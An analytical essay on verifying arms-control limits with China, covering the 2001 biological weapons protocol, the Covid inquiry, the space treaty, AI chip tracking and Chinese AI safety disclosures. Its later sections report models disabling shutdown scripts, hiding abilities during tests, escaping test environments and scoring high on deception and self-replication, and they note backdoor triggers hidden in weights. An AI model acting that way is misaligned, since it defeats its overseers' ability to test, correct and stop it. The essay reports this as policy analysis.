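In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to break the deadlock with a 210-page compromise. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, describes how its clarification visits would have worked. A country whose declaration was in doubt had 30 days to reply in writing, and meetings followed if the reply did not settle the matter. The head of the organisation could then suggest that the country offer a visit. If the country offered none within 21 days, the executive council could order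 one by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. If the doubt concerned an undeclared site, the country could choose ordinary consultations instead.

These rules were mild. On a transparency visit, the host would decide how much the visitors saw. The text also capped the number of these visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. The text exempted many large drug companies from the visits at least until the protocol's first review conference, due within five years of the protocol taking effect. China still called the text "one-sided" in its treatment of clarification visits, investigations, declarations and trade.

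A majority of the council would have had to approve any investigation of a suspect site. This was already much weaker than the rule for chemical challenge inspections, which go ahead unless the council votes to stop them. China also wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation. Ward reports that it joined Russia in insisting that the protocol not allow investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk.

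Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thought China's motives "obscure and open to various interpretations", even though his government suspected China of keeping an illegal biological weapons programme. He was sure, however, that Russia was protecting illicit work. China had some ordinary reasons for caution, including commercial secrets and its experience in the *Yinhe* affair, when American intelligence had wrongly accused a Chinese ship. These reasons explain why China wanted consultations first, but they explain less well why it wanted to rule out outbreak investigations altogether.

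China also had aims that had little to do with inspectors. It wanted countries to declare past weapons programmes going back to 1925, which would have covered Japan's wartime programme. It wanted to abolish the Australia Group, a mostly Western set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. As with the test ban, China did not want to be bound unless the United States was, so it said it would insist that the protocol take effect only after more than half the convention's members had ratified it, along with Britain, Russia and the United States.

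China's tactics were slow. *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (Rissanen, 2001) describes the February 2001 session, where China opposed any move from the existing draft to a compromise text by the chairman. The draft had around 1,400 brackets marking disputed wording. In May, with fewer than 30 working days left, China and six other countries asked to return to that draft. They did not explain how this would lead to agreement sooner, and it is hard to see how it could have.

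### The American rejection and China's call for a protocol

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected Tóth's text and said no amendment could make it acceptable. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American military and commercial secrets at risk. He told reporters that "not having this Protocol is better than having one" (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Few other governments had expected the United States to reject the whole format of the negotiations as well as the draft, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

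Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because China, Iran, Russia and others would have held out for terms that Western governments could not accept. But an official close to the talks told the Arms Control Association that the United States was the only participating country that did not support the protocol. By late July, some fifty countries had endorsed Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the protocol, though Rissanen's *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (2001) mentions a suspicion that some did so to look good before the Americans walked out. Nobody can know whether China would have signed. It did not comment until the last day of the session, when it blamed "the position of one country".

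Since then China has kept calling for a protocol. In its November 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office advocated a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism" and a new global agency for biological arms control. The office did not say what inspectors would be allowed to do.

The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) states that the group does not replace the 1994 mandate to negotiate a protocol, so that mandate still stands. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report, formally or informally. The United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification,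 and Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The group works by consensus, and its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, the result on verification will be another working group to discuss it, and inspections will still be a long way off.

China can therefore call for a protocol at the moment whether it wants inspections or fears them, since the United States would probably block one. Lewis (1998), in *Handshake with the Dragon*, a master's thesis by an American naval officer, predicted something like this three years before the talks collapsed. Using a model of how Chinese ministries and the army bargain over policy, he concluded that the army might accept inspections if the United States did, in the hope of gaining trade and technology. If the United States refused, China would support inspections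 only in words. The prediction has held up well, but Lewis assumed that China probably had a weapons programme to hide, and China might have behaved the same way without one.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system. If he or a successor changed American policy and offered a serious draft, China, which has called for verification, would have to accept it or explain why not. China might accept something, since it has accepted chemical inspections, but its bargaining in 2001 is a reason to expect a long argument about who could start an investigation.

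China has been more willing to ask for investigations of other countries. Meier and Staack note that it backed what they call Russia's "baseless accusations" about Western-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022, it was the only country to vote with Russia in the Security Council for an investigation.

### Access to laboratories after Covid-19

The inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 is the best recent test of how much access to its laboratories China will give foreigners, although it was a health inquiry and not an arms inspection. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no right to enter a laboratory, and no agreed rules covered what China could withhold.

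In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving WHO investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China reacted angrily and over the following months restricted imports of Australian barley, beef and wine, though it gave other official reasons. The inquiry that went ahead was a joint study by equal numbers of foreign and Chinese experts, and the two sides had to agree on the report.

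The foreign experts reached Wuhan in January 2021 and spent half of their four weeks there in quarantine. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for the raw data on 174 early patients and received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said that privacy law prevented some data from leaving the country but that the foreign experts had been able to see it. Peter Daszak, another of the foreign experts, said China had given the team important new information, but he had worked with the Wuhan institute for years.

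The joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of the investigation that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of health, rejected the plan as arrogant towards science.

When a new WHO advisory group reported in June 2025, China had not supplied three things the WHO had asked for: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group thought the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without the missing information.

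China answers that it has shared what it knows and already hosted the WHO's experts, and that the search should move to other countries, including the United States. Its officials have repeatedly called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory. The State Council Information Office also points out that China shared the virus's complete genome. But a Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, was the first to release it publicly, on 11 January 2020, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

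China's secrecy is weak evidence that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors when it had no weapons to hide, and a government can fear embarrassment without being guilty. The episode is better evidence of why China is secretive. Military weakness can't explain why it withheld lists of market animals and hospital patients, because they would not help anyone find a missile. Fear of being blamed for a pandemic can explain it, which fits the view that the party guards its reputation as closely as its weapons. An arms treaty would give inspectors firmer rights than the WHO had, but inspectors investigating an outbreak could still find something embarrassing. This may help explain why China objected to outbreak investigations in 2001.

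### The space treaty

In February 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty on space weapons at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. They revised it in 2014. Under their draft, states would promise not to place any weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against one another's satellites. A 1967 treaty already bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons.

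The draft has no verification system, so it would be a declared limit, like no-first-use. The 2014 version says only that a later protocol could cover measures for checking compliance.

The United States objected that nobody could verify whether a country was complying with the draft treaty. It also objected that the draft would let states build and store space weapons on the ground, ready to launch, and keep missiles that can hit satellites from Earth. China had tested such a missile in January 2007, destroying one of its own weather satellites and leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The treaty would therefore have restricted weapons China feared, such as American missile interceptors in space, while letting China keep the kind of missile it had just tested.

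China and Russia replied that verification in space was too difficult and expensive for the time being, and that insisting on it would delay a useful ban. They preferred to agree on the ban first and add verification when technology and politics allowed. Verification is indeed difficult, because a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also disable it, and an inspector who checked cargoes before launch would see spy satellites too. The United States was in a weak position to complain, since in 2008 it had said that an effectively verifiable ban on such weapons was impossible. But under the Chinese and Russian approach, the parties might never agree on verification later, and the other side would already have given up its weapons.

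Western governments would rather regulate what states do in space than which objects they put there, as Meier and Staack explain. Conduct is often easier to see. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and that December 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on others to do the same. Such a limit needs no inspectors, because a test scatters debris that radars can track. China voted against the resolution, arguing that it would leave countries free to develop and deploy the weapons. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to China's own draft treaty, which does not stop anyone from developing weapons on the ground.

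In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office asks for effective verification of biological weapons but recommends the draft space treaty without mentioning verification. The United States has been just as inconsistent. It rejected the biological protocol partly because the protocol could not verify compliance, and it rejected the space treaty because the treaty had no verification measures. Both governments seem to decide whether they want a limit before they decide how much verification to demand.

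China's support for verification in principle shows that it does not reject inspectors on principle, and it gives other governments a promise they can cite. But that support is poor evidence of what China would let inspectors do. In 2001 China's objections were about who could order a visit, whether the host could refuse, and whether an outbreak of disease was sufficient grounds for an investigation. The white paper addresses none of these points. To find out how far China would go, another government could offer it the compulsory clarification visits from Tóth's text and see whether it accepts them.

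## Chip tracking and other ways to verify limits on AI

No arms control treaty covers the training of AI models, so nobody knows how China would treat inspectors who came to check it. Researchers have written detailed proposals for such checks. China has reacted to one of the techniques, making chips report their location, because American politicians wanted in 2025 to require it for exported AI chips.

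Most proposals focus on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A company needs thousands of these chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and only a few factories can make them, so they are easier to track than software or ideas.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for China and the United States to lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. This limit is very strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist yet, but their limit is useful for working out what inspectors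 would have to find.

If an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the banned run would take 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand H100s could finish it in 29 days. The draft would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and 16 would need almost five years.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

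The simplest check would be for each government to declare its data centres and let inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that this could begin immediately and argue that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. However, this means that the first methods available would also be the most intrusive.

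Inspectors who count declared chips may still miss hidden ones. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and their cooling equipment is conspicuous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find those above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. But 10,000 H100s could complete the banned run in about three days. A developer could also spread the training across several smaller sites, so inspectors might have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips.

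Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch could attribute another 1.1 million only to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Someone who secretly gathered 1% of these 4.5 million chips could finish the banned run in less than a day.

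New chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Monitors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They also expect that search to get harder as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute.

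### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored inside it. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets the greatest distance the chip can be from the server:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

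Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a message and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. The nearest sizeable Chinese city, Sanya, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would put the chip within 400 km, but a careful inspector would use the 600 km limit in case the signal took a faster route.

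A slow reply proves much less, because cables take detours and networks get busy. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 20 milliseconds to respond without having moved. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so the method can wrongly suggest that a chip has left but should not make a distant chip appear nearby. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

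Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even tiny delays in the equipment affect the result. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from another nearby. It also cannot show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company can rent chips abroad over the internet.

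The secret key is the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could put it in another computer near the server, and that computer would answer the server while the real chip worked elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. They re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

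The method is otherwise fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only have to update the software built into its chips.

American officials want this method to show that a chip is not in China. Under an agreement with China, inspectors would instead want to confirm that a Chinese chip was still in the data centre where China had declared it. They would need trusted servers near that data centre, inside China. China might accept some servers as part of a worldwide network but object to extra ones around its most important data centres, as it did with test ban sensors near Lop Nur.

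### Checking what the chips do

An inspector who knows where every chip is still does not know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data centre records every job its chips run. Inspectors check enough of the record to show that too little chip time is left over for a banned training run.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. The banned run takes 29,000, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the chip-days to rule it out. If a country had ten such data centres and could train one model across all of them, inspectors would have to account for 99%.

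Inspectors could re-run randomly chosen pieces of this work and check whether the results matched. If 5% of the pieces were false and inspectors re-ran 100 pieces, their chance of missing every false one would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. New START's missile inspections worked on the same principle. But to re-run a training job, inspectors need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The two governments would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart consider "a tall order".

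Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to it. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections comes to 200 gigabytes, while the answer to a user's question might be a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the group's connection to everything else. The group could still answer questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this is one of the more promising methods, because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and inspectors never see code.

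A more ambitious idea is to put a tamper-proof processor next to each chip. The processor could check the chip's memory against the job the data centre had declared, or control which other chips the chip could connect to. In principle, inspectors would learn only whether the chip had been used within the rules. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

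The methods differ in how much they would reveal and in how soon inspectors could use them:

| Method | What the other side would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | The number, type and exact location of the chips, and anything else the inspectors see | Possible now |
| Satellites and electricity use | Where the big data centres are and roughly how large | In use, but unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
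| Signal timing | Roughly where each chip is | Works on some Nvidia chips, but a government could probably defeat it |
| Limits on connections between chips | How the data centre connects its chips | Needs minor changes to equipment and regular access |
| Tamper-proof processor | Whether each chip kept to the rules | Needs years of development |
| Re-running training jobs | Code and data, unless the data centre is secure | Needs years of development |

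Some of these methods may also miss improvements to a model because they focus on its first, very large training run. Developers can improve a model afterwards with further training, or by letting it use more compute to answer each question. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may eventually have to cover both. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who can expose almost any kind of cheating. China is unlikely to welcome these measures, since it objected to intelligence from human sources in the test ban talks.

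### The H20 affair

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls and sold in China. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling it there, and Nvidia prepared to return to the Chinese market.

American politicians were meanwhile looking for ways to stop smugglers from taking more powerful chips to China. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, proposed a similar bill. In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to "ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern".

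China was already suspicious of foreign chips. On 21 July, shortly before the plan came out, the Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", hidden ways for a manufacturer to control a device or collect its data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips instead. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents.

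Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. The regulator gave two reasons for suspicion: American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither reason is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". It soon published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued there that governments should not require such features.

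Over the following weeks the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the guidance was strongest for government and national security work. But in January 2026 China let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner.

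China may have had several reasons for the summons. It wanted to help Chinese chipmakers and was in trade talks with the United States. Officials had also taken offence at American remarks, such as the US commerce secretary's public description of the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip that was not very advanced. The cyberspace regulator had disrupted another American chip company in 2023, when it ruled that products from the memory chip maker Micron had failed a security review. Some Chinese companies had to remove them.

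The H200 purchases suggest that China did not consider every Nvidia chip too dangerous to use. But they don't show that the security worry was a pretext. A government could reasonably let an internet company use a chip that it would not want in a military computer, and the August guidance made roughly that distinction.

The worry also had some basis in American writing. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and four of them include kill switches, which would let someone disable chips remotely. A location check alone is much less powerful, because a chip can report where it is without letting anyone turn it off. But both features may depend on software that the manufacturer writes and updates, and a Chinese buyer would find it hard to confirm that an update had added only the location check.

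### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a passage saying that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring one, or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's performance. The bill also gives exporters some choice about how to track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists visits to data centres, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signal timing as options.

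In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm his account.

In July 2026 senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December, the day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the committee. By 9 December all three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on course to pass it within days,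 according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Nvidia had started to track chips without waiting for a law to require it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that non-US "neocloud" companies, which rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software helps customers prove to US export officials which chips they have and where. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delay as well as data from the servers.

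Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News notes that only Nvidia's newer chips support the signed reports the software relies on, and that a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake a location. The software is a reasonable tool against ordinary smugglers but much less suitable for verifying an agreement with a government, which could keep the chips for months and hire specialists to extract their keys.

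In the H20 dispute, the Chinese regulator was right that Nvidia could develop tracking, since the company introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. But customers know they are running the software, and nothing Nvidia has announced would let the company shut down their chips, so Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor of the kind China alleged.

### Three Chinese objections

The most prominent Chinese objection is to foreign control of the hardware. The Ministry of State Security and the cyberspace regulator both described a chip that would be in a Chinese data centre but controlled by someone in the United States.

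This objection would probably become manageable if the two countries designed the monitoring device together. An international body could certify the devices, as with the test ban's sensors, and each side could take apart a random sample to look for hidden features. Chinese engineers would have to take part from the start, since Western research groups produced both Scher and Thiergart's proposals and Koopmanschap and Barten's review. Even a trustworthy device would not prove that the American chip next to it was safe.

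China also objects that the United States wants tracking to enforce one-sided export controls. In July 2026, after reports that the three bills would be added to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. In the statement, which Chow (2026) quotes in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, the embassy complained about damage to supply chains and to Chinese companies but didn't reject monitoring compute under an agreement.

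This objection would largely disappear if the same rules applied to American data centres and China got relief from the controls. The United States would give up a lot, because the controls are one of its main advantages over China. China would also want some assurance that relief would last, because a later American president could bring the controls back and target them better, having learned from the agreement exactly which chips China had.

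China might also object that monitoring would expose how much compute it has. Neither the regulator's notice nor the embassy's statement mentions this, so this is an inference from China's argument about nuclear weapons that equal openness harms the weaker side more. This objection is the most likely to persist, because applying the rules to both countries would not remove it.

A list of China's chips would show how much compute China had in total and how much of it came from Chinese factories. Rivals could also tell how far Chinese chips lagged behind, which matters to anyone who believes that falling behind invites attack. The list would include smuggled chips too. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Huang acknowledged at his December hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The chips' serial numbers could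 help American investigators find the companies that had supplied them, so China would probably want an amnesty before it let inspectors read the numbers.

Secrecy protects data centres less than it protects missiles, because a big data centre cannot move and satellites can already see it. An inventory of the chips in China's largest data centres would not help an enemy much in bombing them. Wu Riqiang thought that China could safely publish a rough total for its warheads, and the same reasoning applies more strongly to chips. China would still have an interest in hiding how strong or weak its AI industry is, and any military work done in the same buildings.

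A tamper-proof processor that reported only whether a chip had obeyed the rules would expose much less than an inventory would. But it would take years to develop, and the visits that could begin now would reveal the most. A near-term agreement would therefore have to rely on something like the managed access that China accepts at its chemical plants. For example, inspectors might count sealed cabinets of chips and open only a few, chosen at random.

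Neither joint design nor relief from controls would remove China's commercial motive. The government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it might keep discouraging them from buying Nvidia's chips even if it were satisfied that those chips were safe.

### When China makes its own chips

Much of the case for tracking chips depends on the United States and its partners dominating the supply chain. American officials can ask Nvidia for its sales records and TSMC for its production figures, and Congress can require new software in exported chips. Chips still leak out of this supply chain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

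None of these methods works for a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Chinese factory makes. Nvidia has no record of it, and Congress cannot order its designers to add a location check. The United States would have to rely on China's own production figures or send inspectors to the factories, where they might learn how advanced China's manufacturing is. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that an agreement would halt production at any factory that monitors could not track. Halting production would be a lot to ask of a country that has spent years trying to become independent of foreign suppliers.

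Foreign chipmaking equipment still gives the United States and its partners some leverage over Chinese factories. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the finest circuits. But if China buys fewer American chips, American suppliers can count a smaller share of its compute. The AI Overwatch Act would keep the newest Nvidia chips out of China, and China's own warnings about backdoors push buyers towards domestic chips.

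Verification would then depend less on what American companies know and more on what China allows. Cameras, electricity meters and limits on the connections between chips could still work, because they don't depend on who made the chips. But inspectors need to be in the building to install them and make sure nobody interferes with them.

Chinese chips would also make some monitoring easier for China to accept, since it would no longer have to worry about an American kill switch. The United States would then have the problem that China raised over the H20, because its inspectors would rely on reports from chips that a rival had designed and made.

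## Civilian AI safety: what China publishes and what it lets outsiders check

Most leading Chinese AI developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own computers. Foreigners have never had this kind of access to Chinese missiles. Chinese institutes also publish safety frameworks and some test results. But no foreign inspector has a right to enter a Chinese AI laboratory or to see a model before its release.

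### What an open-weight model reveals

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it published a technical report along with the weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, a fragment of a word. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb turns these figures into an estimate of the compute:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

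DeepSeek's training compute is about three times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An inspector could confirm the number of parameters by opening the model file. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm, because the file doesn't record it. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text, it would have needed twice as much compute, but the file would be the same size. DeepSeek also said that its published training cost excluded earlier research and experiments.

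The weights are much more informative about what the finished model can do. Testers can question it as often as they like, retrain it to stop it refusing requests, and study its inner workings, all without the developer's knowledge. American and British government institutes did some testing of this kind in July 2026, on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and did not need China's consent. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) notes that the institutes rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. Outsiders can't do the same with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the companies keep their weights secret and decide who may test them. Chinese developers therefore let outsiders check more about finished models than their American rivals do.

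A limit on AI would mostly concern what happens before a release. Published weights do not show what data the developer used, which versions it discarded, or whether it has a stronger unreleased model. A developer could also train a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret phrase, and nobody has a reliable way to find such a trigger by examining the weights.

Open weights also arrive too late to be much use as a safeguard, because once foreign testers can download a dangerous model, so can everyone else. TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit rules that the developer designed alone.

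### What developers publish about dangerous abilities

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, try to break their own models' safeguards before release, and be more open about how their models work. They did not say what test result would make them hold a model back.

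Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, went further in July 2025 with their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, while one that crosses a "red line" is too dangerous to develop further or release without drastic changes.

The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and published the results. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication, but no model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for help with biological and chemical weapons. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these results are dated. They are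 still useful evidence about disclosure, because a Chinese institute published unflattering findings about Chinese models.

The leading American developers publish more about their own models than Chinese developers do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction). It also covers how the company investigates serious incidents and reports them to outsiders. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024 and updated it in April 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually publish test results for dangerous abilities when they release a major model. Chinese technical reports usually concentrate on a model's design and performance.

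The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, tries to score these differences in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all received a D or D−, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. The main gap was between the top three companies and the other five, so nationality explains only part of the difference in grades.

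This method rewards companies for publishing plans and answering questions, but a company can do both while building something dangerous. Outsiders also usually can't confirm that an American company has followed its own framework. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the updated framework still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". The American frameworks are more detailed than the Chinese ones, but they are mostly declared limits.

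### Official warnings about losing control

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version, in September 2025, classified risks in more detail and added principles for grading their severity. The third followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's report on the release of Framework 3.0 (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20.

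The third version discusses loss of control at some length. TC260 warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. It describes industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and escaped from test environments into real systems. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law.

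President Xi Jinping has started to use similar language. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and a global governance framework based on consensus. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American export controls. He did not propose any way for countries to check on one another.

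It is unclear what Xi meant by control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, which collected expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she was unsure whether Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also mean politically obedient or free of foreign technology. TC260's examples two months later make it more plausible that the concern is losing control of AI systems themselves, at least for the specialists who advise the government.

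Some of those specialists have publicly raised concerns about advanced AI. In February 2025 China set up CnAISDA, a network of existing institutes that serves as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists statements by CnAISDA's leaders. Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. MIRI chose encouraging statements, so the memo is a poor guide to how common these views are.

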